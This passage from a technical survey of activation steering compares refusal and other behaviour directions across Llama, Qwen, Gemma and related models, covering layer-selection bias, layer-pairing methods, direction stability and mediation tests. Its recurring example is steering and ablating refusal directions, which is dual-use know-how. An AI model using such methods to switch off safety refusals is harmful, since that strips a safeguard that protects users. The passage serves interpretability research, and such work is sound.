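Suppose carried directions have no real effect, and noise makes the measured change in the refusal rate vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. The largest of 896 independent measurements would average about 0.16, or 3.2 standard deviations above zero. Someone who reported only that pair of layers would report a rise of about 16 percentage points. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so there are fewer independent measurements than pairs, but the largest of even 50 would average about 0.11.

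*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measured this inflation in models of brain-wave recordings, not language models. Choosing the best layer on test data instead of validation data raised the score by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. In 9 of 36 cases, a middle layer seemed to beat the model's output only because of this choice. The advantage remained in another 11 cases, but in the case with the largest advantage, an untrained copy of the model showed the same pattern, so that advantage came from the architecture, not training.

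### Choosing the site first

The simplest remedy is to choose the layer and position on one set of prompts, freeze them, and measure the effect on another set. This leaves only one test, so the corrections for multiple testing in the previous section are unnecessary.

Some researchers choose the layer by a fixed rule. *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training* (2026) always adds its vectors one layer past the middle, which is layer 15 in a model with 28 layers. Selecting the layer with validation examples instead also gave layer 15 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but gave layer 10 in Llama-3.2-3B, although both models have 28 layers. A fixed rule prevents researchers from searching across layers, but it can miss a good layer.

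Searching on validation data is more common. *SteeringSafety* (2025) tries every second layer between 25 and 80 per cent of the depth, with up to seven strengths. For a single direction in a 32-layer model, that is up to about 63 combinations. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chooses the layer for its probes by cross-validation within the training data. It selects the steering layers separately, which is sensible because the best vectors for reading and steering differ.

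*TopoSteer* (2026) ranks layers by how the activations used to extract the direction are arranged, without using steering results. Such a rule can't favour layers where two models happen to agree. We can avoid this bias too by choosing each model's layer using only that model's native direction. Kim and Han instead chose layers to maximise agreement between families.

Even a fair choice of layer can be nearly arbitrary. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), layer 14 of a Qwen model scored 0.589 for steering and layer 16 scored 0.561, but the text was more coherent at layer 16. Other prompts could easily have reversed the order, so we should doubt a match with Llama that holds at layer 14 but not at layer 16.

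### Reading the whole grid

A frozen site gives one fair result, and the full grid shows whether nearby sites give similar results. In this invented example, each entry is the effect of a direction transferred from a Llama layer to a Qwen layer, as a share of the native effect.

| | Qwen 8 | Qwen 12 | Qwen 16 | Qwen 20 | Qwen 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.02 | −0.04 | 0.03 |
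| Llama 12 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Llama 16 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.33 | −0.02 |
| Llama 20 | −0.03 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Llama 24 | 0.61 | 0.02 | −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The highest value, 0.61, is the least convincing of the large ones because it pairs a late Llama layer with an early Qwen layer and the entries next to it are near zero. The nine entries of at least 0.30 along the diagonal form a connected region, which independent noise is much less likely to produce than a single high value.

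But the noise isn't fully independent. Each block only adds to the residual stream, so neighbouring layers hold similar activations, and a chance match at one layer can also appear at the next. To find out how large a region chance would produce, we can repeat the whole search for each of 199 random transports, as in the previous section, and record the largest connected region of entries of at least 0.30. If no random transport produces a region of nine or more entries, the p-value for the observed region is 1/200.

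Applying the direction at a deliberately wrong site is a further check. In the Llama-Qwen experiment described in the previous section, the carried direction had no effect when applied at the wrong layer. This could be because the map does not fit the activations at that layer, or because the direction does not matter there. Fitting a new map for the wrong layer tests the second possibility. The wrong layer should also be far from the right one, and the dose has to be rescaled because activations grow with depth.

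The same reasoning applies to token positions. If a refusal direction works at the end of the prompt because the computation there determines whether the model answers, adding the direction only in the last sentence of a long answer should hardly change whether the model refuses.

### Which layer corresponds to which?

We need a rule for pairing layers before we can draw the diagonal of such a grid. Pairing by relative depth matches layer 10 of 28 in Qwen with layer 11 of 32 in Llama, since 10 × 32/28 is about 11.4 and the rule rounds down. Counting back from the output matches Qwen's layer 10 with Llama's layer 14, because both are 18 layers from the end. A third option is to compute a similarity score, such as CKA, for every pair of layers and give the most similar pairs the most weight.

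All three rules assume that layers correspond in the same way for every behaviour. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) casts doubt on this. The table shows the layer where one kind of steering vector worked best.

| Behaviour | Qwen | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 21 | 16 | 15 |
| Sycophancy | 14 | 14 | 19 |
| Toxicity | 10 | 20 | 21 |
| Refusal | 20 | 10 | 8 |

In Qwen, the best layer for toxicity comes before the best layer for refusal, but in Llama and Mistral it comes after. No pairing of Qwen's layers with those of Llama or Mistral can match both behaviours while keeping the layers in order. The evidence is weak, however, because steering often moved the behaviour the wrong way even at the best layer. This happened in 71 per cent of cases for refusal in Qwen, so the position of that layer may not be meaningful.

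Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, let a trained map decide how to pair the layers. Their method, MATCHA, predicts each layer of one model from a weighted mixture of all the layers of the other:

ŷₗ = F(Σⱼ aₗⱼ xⱼ)

Here xⱼ is the first model's activation at layer j, and the weights aₗⱼ add up to 1 for each layer l of the second model. For example, layer 10 of the second model might combine layers 10, 11 and 12 of the first model, with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The function F converts the mixture to the second model's coordinates and is the same for all layers. The weights are computed from the first model's activations, so they change from prompt to prompt.

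Sudakov and colleagues trained such maps for 42 ordered pairs drawn from seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. For models of equal depth, the real activation closest to the prediction belonged to the right prompt in 83 per cent of cases, compared with 73 per cent when they paired layers by relative depth. The learned weights mostly followed relative depth, but each layer drew on several neighbouring layers. The pattern was less clear for pairs that included Gemma.

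Neighbouring layers contain much of the same information, so averaging them can improve a prediction even if each layer has a single true counterpart. The band therefore doesn't prove that a function located in one layer of Llama is spread over several in Qwen.

Steering is a better test of the pairing. The researchers transferred refusal-related directions between the models, chose the layer and strength on validation prompts, and then tested once on three other sets of prompts. On one of these sets, pairing by relative depth produced the intended behaviour on at most 0.5 per cent of prompts for seven of the 42 pairs. MATCHA reached nearly 90 per cent for two of those seven, but relative depth did better than MATCHA in 14 other pairs, sometimes by a wide margin.

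The seven failures may have occurred because the models have different numbers of layers. Pairing a 28-layer model one-to-one with a 36-layer model leaves eight layers without a partner, and a direction from one of those eight never reaches the model being steered. In all seven failures, the direction came from the model with more layers. Command-V, an earlier method that also pairs layers by relative depth but fits a separate map for each pair, worked far better in five of the seven cases. The problem is therefore probably how this version was built rather than the use of relative depth to pair layers.

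The learned layer map doesn't have a clear advantage either. It came first among seven methods in 10 to 12 of the 42 pairs, depending on the set of prompts. A plain neural network that received all the layers at once, with no explicit pairing, came first in 8 to 12. On the set with the seven failures, the plain network averaged a 45 per cent success rate, compared with 43 for MATCHA and 31 for relative depth, although it was much worse at predicting activations. Sudakov and colleagues also used the validation prompts to choose the sign of each dose, so success doesn't show that a direction kept its sign.

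### Stable vectors and stable effects

Researchers can mean two things when they call a direction stable across layers. A *stable vector* has similar coordinates at neighbouring sites in one model. With a *stable effect*, the functional signature stays similar when researchers intervene at a different site, even if they have to change the vector.

Within one model, all layers share the coordinates of the residual stream, so we can compute the cosine between directions from different layers. A high cosine is partly automatic, because each block adds to what is already in the stream. Suppose the refusal direction has length 1 at layer 10 and each later block adds a perpendicular vector of length 0.5. The cosine between the directions at layers 10 and 11 is 1/√1.25, or 0.89, even though the added vector is unrelated to the old direction. If the added vectors are also perpendicular to each other,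 the cosine between the directions at layers 10 and 20 is still 0.53.

The same vector can have an effect at one layer and lose it at a later one. For example, a model with two coordinates might have a block between layers 10 and 15 that copies the first coordinate into the second, and a block after layer 15 that reads only the second and produces refusals. Adding a vector along the first coordinate would then affect refusals at layer 10 but not at layer 15.

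| Vector added | Effect on refusal at layer 10 | Effect on refusal at layer 15 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | +1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | +1 | +1 |

If harmful prompts differ from harmless ones by (1, 0) at layer 10, they differ by (1, 1) at layer 15, after the copying. Adding each layer's own difference of means raises refusals by 1 at both layers, even though the vector has turned by 45 degrees. Adding (1, 0) at layer 15 has no effect, because the copying has already happened.

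Llama's and Qwen's coordinates don't correspond, so we can directly compare only the stability of the directions' effects. To do this, we check whether each effect persists over a similar range of layers and token positions in both models.

### Directions for correct reasoning

Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, found directions that were stable across positions but didn't control the behaviour they represented. They trained a four-layer transformer with 3 million parameters to combine six numbers into a target. For instance, it can reach 425 from 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 by computing 10 × 50 − 75. If it starts with 6 × 75 = 450, it can no longer reach 425 and has to go back. They could therefore label every step by whether the target was still reachable, and every trace by whether the final answer was right.

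They extracted directions for correctness at many points in the traces, such as at an operator or a result. For K directions of length one with average ū, their cross-position stability is

S = (K‖ū‖² − 1) / (K − 1)

S equals the average cosine over all pairs of positions. For two directions 60 degrees apart, ‖ū‖² is 0.75, so S is 0.5, the cosine of 60 degrees.

A direction's stability depended on the extraction method and the type of component it came from. Differences of means were the most stable across positions in every type of component. These directions and the probe directions were more stable in the attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block, than in the residual stream or the feed-forward blocks. The third method optimised a vector directly to make correct answers more likely, and its vectors were not more stable in the attention heads.

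Nwadike and colleagues also compared directions from neighbouring positions. Some of the agreement between these directions could come from the task, since going back nearly always restores a state from which the target can be reached. But attention heads were also the most stable during ordinary arithmetic steps, where this explanation doesn't apply.

Probes predicted whether the final answer would be right, ranking a correct trace above an incorrect one about 94 per cent of the time near the end. Steering the attention heads with the same directions hardly helped. In the best results on 256 test puzzles, differences of means corrected five answers and spoiled four, while optimised vectors corrected five and spoiled three. Steering with probe directions in all 22 attention heads corrected three and spoiled seven. The model normally gets about 71 per cent of puzzles right, so there should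 have been roughly 74 wrong answers to correct. With so few answers changed, we can't rule out a small benefit.

The pushes changed the length of the traces and how often the model backtracked, so they weren't simply too weak. Correctness may be unusually hard to steer, since the right next step differs from puzzle to puzzle and one fixed vector can't supply it. A refusal takes much the same form each time, so the study gives no reason to expect refusal directions to fail. It does show that stability across positions can't establish control.

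### Features that recur without doing much

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrence Is Not Enough*, reached a similar conclusion about features that recur across languages, rather than across layers or positions. They used sparse autoencoders to search for features that make Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 4B start translating, and repeated the search in four settings with different combinations of English, Chinese and Japanese. To pass, a feature had to be active in most examples, and removing it had to move the model's final hidden state in a consistent direction.

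In each model, 22 features passed in all four settings. The researchers then doubled each feature's activity or set it to zero. Only one feature per model clearly improved translations when doubled and worsened them when set to zero. The table gives the changes in COMET, an automatic score of translation quality, across the four settings.

| Feature | Activity doubled | Activity removed |
|---|---|---|
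| Gemma 2, layer 10 | +2.33 to +5.22 | −5.85 to −0.49 |
| Gemma 3, layer 20 | +0.59 to +2.23 | −4.15 to −3.29 |

These two features also worked far beyond the settings in which Nguyen and colleagues found them. In all 23 language combinations tested, doubling the Gemma 2 feature improved translations and removing it worsened them. The same changes to the Gemma 3 feature had both effects in 22 of the 23.

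The count of one in 22 depends partly on requiring large effects. In Gemma 3, six other features had the expected sign in all eight tests, usually with changes of less than one point. If the signs were random and independent, each feature would have a 1 in 256 chance of this, so we would expect far fewer than six. In Gemma 2, no other feature had the expected sign in all eight tests, and two had the opposite sign in all eight. Recurrence therefore seems to carry some information about a feature's effect, but we can't use it to predict how large the effect is, or even reliably whether the feature helps or harms.

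Recurrence still helped narrow the search. The researchers tested 20 Gemma 2 features that had passed in the first setting but not in all four, and doubling them never raised the score by more than 0.65 points. The strong feature was on the list of 22, but only an intervention could identify it.

When comparing Llama with Qwen, consistency across layers and positions also makes it less likely that a match is due to chance at a single site, and it shows how far the match extends. But it can't replace a causal test, because both models could represent harmfulness consistently across many layers without using that representation to decide whether to refuse.

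### When a real direction should work at only one stage

We shouldn't require every direction to work at every layer and token position. The translation feature, for example, seems to start the task rather than choose the words. When Gemma 2 translated from English to Chinese, 36 per cent of its normal outputs failed a check for being in Chinese. Doubling the feature at the last token of the prompt reduced this to 22 per cent, and removing it raised it to 53 per cent. Doubling the feature may have little effect once the model is already translating, so a weak effect in the middle of an answer would fit this explanation.

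The stage can also come at different depths in different models. Layer 10 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B is at a relative depth of 0.38, while layer 20 of 34 in Gemma 3 4B is at 0.59. Pairing layers by relative depth would have matched layer 10 with layer 13 and missed the feature with the similar effect at layer 20. Aligning models by an event instead of by depth, as Armstrong did, avoids this problem.

Even for a direction tied to one stage, the layers where adding it works should form a connected range that ends where the model has finished using it. For example, if the blocks that use the direction lie between layers 14 and 17, adding it at layer 13 should usually work too, because the residual stream carries it forward, but adding it at layer 18 would be too late. An effect at layer 14 alone, with none at layers 13 or 15, would need a specific explanation, such as a block that cancels the earlier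 addition.

We can use other prompts or directions to locate the stage, then predict the range where the effect will appear before testing for it. If the prediction is right in both Llama and Qwen, failures outside that range support the match. Choosing the range after seeing the results would let us invent a stage to fit them, which only repeats the search for the best of 896 pairings.

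## Does a matching signature mean that the two models compute the same thing?

Suppose that a refusal direction in Llama and one in Qwen have the same dose-response curve, do far better than random transports, and work over similar ranges of layers. We then know that the two models respond to these directions in the same way, but not that both normally use them to decide whether to refuse, or that they do so by the same steps. There are four main objections to that further claim, and each requires different measurements.

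### Different directions can have the same effect

For a small push v, the output scores change by about Jv, where J is the matrix of sensitivities of the scores to the activation. If Jv₀ = 0 for some vector v₀, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect. If the later layers read only the first of two coordinates, for example, adding (1, 0) and adding (1, 3) change the output equally, although the cosine between them is only 0.32. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, use this argument to show that a steering vector's effects don't determine the vector. A signature therefore identifies a class of directions, and a match between Llama and Qwen is a match between two classes.

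These classes are probably large. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* found that on a given prompt, the output's sensitivity is concentrated in effectively 23 directions in Qwen2.5-7B, 25 in Gemma-2-9B, 30 in Mistral-7B and 47 in Llama-3.1-8B, or about 1 per cent of the dimensions in each residual stream. Two vectors that agree in these directions can differ in thousands of others and still have nearly the same effect on the output.

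Researchers also find such vectors without looking for them. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) used seven types of prompt to extract vectors for the same behaviours from Llama-2-7B-Chat. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well and tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours.

In a more extreme case, Venkatesh and Kurapath steered a Llama and a Qwen model for five traits, such as politeness, once with the difference of means and once with the direction along which the activations varied most. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the scores of the steered texts differed by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation. But they compared the steered texts with each other, so the difference would also be small if neither vector had much effect. That seems plausible where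 the vectors point in partly opposite directions.

More varied prompts make the classes smaller. Suppose that on a second prompt, the later layers read the second coordinate instead of the first. Adding (1, 0) now changes nothing, while adding (1, 3) changes the output by 3. Vectors with the same effects on both prompts have to agree in every direction that the later layers read on either prompt. This should help considerably in practice, because the useful directions vary so much between prompts. In most of the models in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, the directions that best promoted the same concept on two prompts had a cosine similarity below 0.2.

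Models can also use different directions for the same computation. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, found this in three small transformers trained to predict sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before. Each model had a three-dimensional subspace that was enough for the task on its own, and removing it reduced accuracy to chance. The three subspaces were nearly perpendicular to each other, but a linear map could turn the contents of one into those of another almost exactly. The rules that took each state to the next also had nearly the same eigenvalues, which don't depend on the choice of coordinates.

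Schiffman found a single direction for grammatical number in each of six language models from the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen lines. Removing it made the models worse at choosing between singular and plural verbs, and flipping it reversed their choice. This is good evidence that all six store the number of the subject on one axis that controls the verb. It is weaker evidence of how they find the subject, because two models could do that quite differently and still store the result on a single axis.

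### A large push can take an unusual route

Steering can also work by forcing the output in a way the model never uses by itself. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* tested this with function vectors for two tasks, changing verbs from present to past tense in Qwen2.5-7B and translating English to Spanish in Llama-3.1-8B.

Each prompt contained ten worked examples. The researchers shuffled the answers among the examples so that the prompt no longer demonstrated the task, then added the function vector at the last token. They measured how much this shifted the model's output from a wrong answer toward the right one. A score of 1 means the shift was as large as the one produced by replacing the last token's activation in every remaining layer with its value for the unshuffled prompt.

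Unshuffling the examples moved the activation at the chosen layer by a median distance of 2.74 in Qwen and 0.78 in Llama. The function vectors had lengths of 210.80 and 20.22, or 77 and 26 times this natural change. The table shows what happened when the researchers used the natural length, and when they tried other directions at the full length.

| Vector added | Score in Qwen | Score in Llama |
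|---|---|---|
| Target task's vector | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Another task's vector | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Natural change for the same prompt, lengthened | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average natural change, lengthened | 0.613 | 0.085 |
| Random direction | 0.175 | −0.316 |
| Target task's vector, shortened to natural length | 0.007 | 0.017 |

At its natural length, the target vector had almost no effect in either model. Copying the whole activation from the unshuffled prompt at that one layer did no better, with scores of 0.014 and −0.015. Successful steering therefore didn't recreate what the model normally does at this site. The model may represent the task at other tokens or across several layers, but the experiment didn't test either possibility.

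The researchers also added the vector and subtracted it again at a later layer. The task-specific effect survived only when they subtracted the vector late in the network, around block 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama. If the early layers had turned the vector into a lasting representation of the task, the effect should have survived an earlier subtraction.

The other rows of the table show that the two models respond differently to the comparison directions. In Llama, only the target vector worked, and the best of the four comparison directions scored 0.085. In Qwen, three of the comparison directions scored at least as high as the target vector, although the uncertainties are too large to rank them. If we had chosen doses at which the target vector scored 0.8 in both models, their entries in the table of effects would have matched, even though we would have found a response to one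 task's direction in Llama and a response to many large pushes in Qwen.

Comparing only with a random direction would not have revealed this, because Qwen's target vector did three times as well as the random one. Only the comparison with other meaningful directions showed that it wasn't special. We can't attribute the difference to the model families either, because the two experiments also differed in task, layer and strength.

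The most direct way to answer this objection is to test with pushes of natural size, and refusal directions do fairly well on this test. Arditi and colleagues induced refusals with a push no longer than the natural difference between harmful and harmless prompts. But they applied it at every token, not just where they had measured the difference, so the total change was still larger than the natural one.

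### A coarse readout makes unlike directions look alike

A readout such as the refusal rate reduces each answer to a yes or no. Many kinds of change can produce the same number, as a study of risk-taking shows. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four models, one each from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Ministral lines. The models played two games, choosing how many cards to turn over in one and how far to inflate a balloon in the other. In both games, going further could win more but risked a loss. The models also filled in two questionnaires, one about personality and one about risk-taking.

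The researchers extracted directions from four kinds of source and measured each effect in standard deviations of the effects of random directions. They counted only effects above 3.5 standard deviations. The table gives medians.

| Source of the direction | Effect on choices in the games | Effect on questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in a game | 6.2 | 6.9 (personality), 33.4 (risk) |
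| The model's own choices in a game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of people who take risks | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Personality profiles that don't mention risk | 0.4 | 8.9 |

If we measured only the games, the directions from instructions and from the model's own choices would both look like directions for risk-taking, but they affect the questionnaire answers differently. The two directions are also geometrically distinct. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed the part that each shared with the other, both kept about 92 per cent of their effect on the games.

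Neither direction seems to represent risk in general. The direction from the model's own choices had only 7 per cent as much effect on the other game as on the game it came from. Much of the effect of the direction from instructions came from superficial cues, since the risky choice in both games is also the larger number. After the researchers removed twelve directions for such cues, this direction kept 32 per cent of its effect on choices, compared with 74 per cent for the direction from the model's own choices. A game in which the cautious choice is the larger number would test this directly.

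A model's choices and self-descriptions can even move in opposite directions. The researchers combined a direction that changes choices with one that changes self-descriptions, giving them opposite signs. In 69 to 89 per cent of cases, depending on the model, it then described itself as more cautious while taking more risks, or the reverse. We therefore can't assume that two directions with the same effect on self-descriptions also have the same effect on behaviour.

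The choice of prompts matters as much as the choice of readout. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, the same direction promoted its concept on some prompts and suppressed it on others. These effects can cancel out in an average, which is another reason to keep the entry for each prompt.

Adding readouts and prompts answers this objection only for the effects we measure. Future signatures add questions about what the model would do next, but two directions can always differ on questions we haven't included.

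### Shared data can produce agreement

Llama and Qwen were both trained on web text, much of it probably the same. If a polite apology often follows a dangerous request in that text, the two models may respond alike because they learned the same pattern, even if they reproduce it through different mechanisms. Their agreement would then be weaker evidence that they compute the same thing than agreement between two models with no training text in common.

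Using the same evaluation prompts adds to the problem. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* measured which tokens gain probability when the model is steered but still writes fluently. About 94.5 per cent of the gain went to tokens already among the most likely 2.5 per cent, and random directions showed the same pattern. If Llama and Qwen give high probability to similar words after a prompt, the lists of words that two directions promote can overlap partly because of the prompt. We can correct for this by comparing the overlap with that of unrelated directions on the same prompts. *SharedSAE* made a similar comparison and still found only partial functional alignment.

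*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) suggests that models can represent a question similarly and then differ in how they answer it. Usama and Chang compared 16 models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. They divided each model at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model's answer would be right. The average similarity between models, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it.

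The exact size of this drop is doubtful, because the same study reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers in another analysis. The size must depend heavily on which layers are treated as coming after the decision. Untrained models also scored higher than trained ones (0.864 compared with 0.612), as they did in Cárdenas Piepereit's comparison.

Another of their results is harder to explain if similar representations come from similar reasoning. The models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830). Only mathematics showed the opposite, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that there are fewer correct ways to do arithmetic than to answer a question about common sense, so successful models have to work more alike. They proposed this after seeing the results, so it still needs a separate test.

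They also argue that the models share information about whether an answer is correct but hardly use it. A probe trained on one model predicted another model's correctness with 66 per cent accuracy, and removing the directions it relied on changed only 1.5 to 5.5 per cent of answers. But always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9 per cent of the time. Such a weak probe may have missed the directions that the models use, which would also explain why removing its directions changed so few answers.

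Researchers can reduce the influence of shared prompts on a signature by extracting the directions from different prompts in each model and testing them on a third set. They can also use tasks with rules invented for the experiment, so that the models can't have memorised the answers. Neither step removes the influence of shared training on the general methods that the models bring to a new task.

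### What each further test can answer

| Test | Objection it helps to answer | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| More prompts and finer readouts | Unlike directions look alike | The directions differ in effects nobody measured |
| Off-target effects, and other directions at the same dose | Any large push would do | Both models respond selectively, but by different steps |
| Natural-sized doses | The push takes an unusual route | The natural routes differ between the models |
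| Ablation as well as addition | The model doesn't normally use the direction | The ablation damages something else, or a backup hides the direction's role |
| Mediation tests | Different mechanisms have the same effect | Several routes are each sufficient |
| Separate prompts and invented tasks | Shared data produces the agreement | Shared training gave both models similar habits |

Ablating a direction might change nothing, even though the model uses it, if the model stores the same information several times. Schiffman trained small transformers on modular addition for far longer than they needed to learn it. The number of dimensions that were enough to do the task stayed about the same, but the number that had to be removed to make the models fail grew a lot. If an ablation changes Llama's behavior but not Qwen's, it could therefore be because Qwen has more copies of the same mechanism.

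In a mediation test, we add the direction, block one later component, and measure how much of the effect is left, to find which components carry it. Kocielnik and colleagues did something similar for their two geometrically separate directions. While steering with each direction, they removed the other direction's components from the activations at every layer, rather than removing what the two shared before steering. The effect on choices then fell to 61 per cent for the direction from instructions and 40 per cent for the one from the model's own choices. So the two effects seem to depend partly on the same later processing, even though the directions start out separate.

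The clearest use of mediation is a second experiment in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*. The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model to follow a series of moves under invented rules and write down the state after each one. They then changed the internal value of a written state without changing the text. If the model computes from that value, the next state it writes should be the result of applying the next move to the edited state.

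The edit produced the expected next state in 80 per cent of cases under one set of rules and 91 per cent under another, compared with about 2 per cent for random edits of the same kind. Changing the next move changed the next state accordingly. A Mistral model trained on the same tasks reached 93 and 94 per cent. This is much stronger evidence of a shared computation than an equal refusal rate, because the same edit has to produce a different result for each move. It also addresses the concern that the models are repeating familiar text, at least for this task.

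But the mediation tests found that the edit's effect took different routes under the two sets of rules, even within Qwen. Under one set, blocking a single attention connection removed 94 per cent of the edit's selective effect. Under the other, blocking any single connection removed no more than about a quarter, and blocking a set of four removed 69 per cent. Similar scores can therefore come from quite different routes. The tests traced routes only in Qwen, so we don't know whether Mistral's are the same.

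Steering the Qwen model with a function vector under the first set of rules produced the intended next state 64 per cent of the time, not far below the 80 per cent for the edit. But only 6 to 13 per cent of the vector's squared length lay in the subspace that held the state. The function vector may produce the same result through a different mechanism, or later layers may convert it into the usual form.

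Finding one route that carries the effect doesn't show that it is the only one. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for sets of internal connections that can complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave the milk to". They found two sets, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that each chose the right name every time with all other connections switched off. The two sets shared only 96 connections.

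This seriously weakens any claim to have found *the* mechanism, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 normally uses both sets. When Chen and colleagues removed the first set from the full model, it chose the right name only 46 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, even though 1,193 of the second set's 1,289 connections remained. Either the 96 shared connections are essential or the rest of the model interferes with the second set. Running a small set of connections alone also puts the model in an unusual state, much as a very large push does.

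We can sometimes test whether two models share a mechanism without identifying it. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) make variants of each model by changing components that don't matter for the task. They then check whether a model's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. The score is 0 if the model's own variant is always closer and 1 if it is closer only half of the time. In a trial with hand-written algorithms for one task, the average score between algorithms that sorted a list and algorithms that counted its entries was 0.01.

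Sun and Toneva applied this test to the same name-completion task. Merullo and colleagues had found one circuit for it in GPT-2 models, and Tigges and colleagues a different one in models from the Pythia family. The test results match these findings, with average scores of 0.13 between the families and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. Two model families can therefore do the same task by different mechanisms, and measurements can detect the difference. The high scores within each family are less conclusive, because models in the same family share much of their training and architecture, which alone might make their activations similar.
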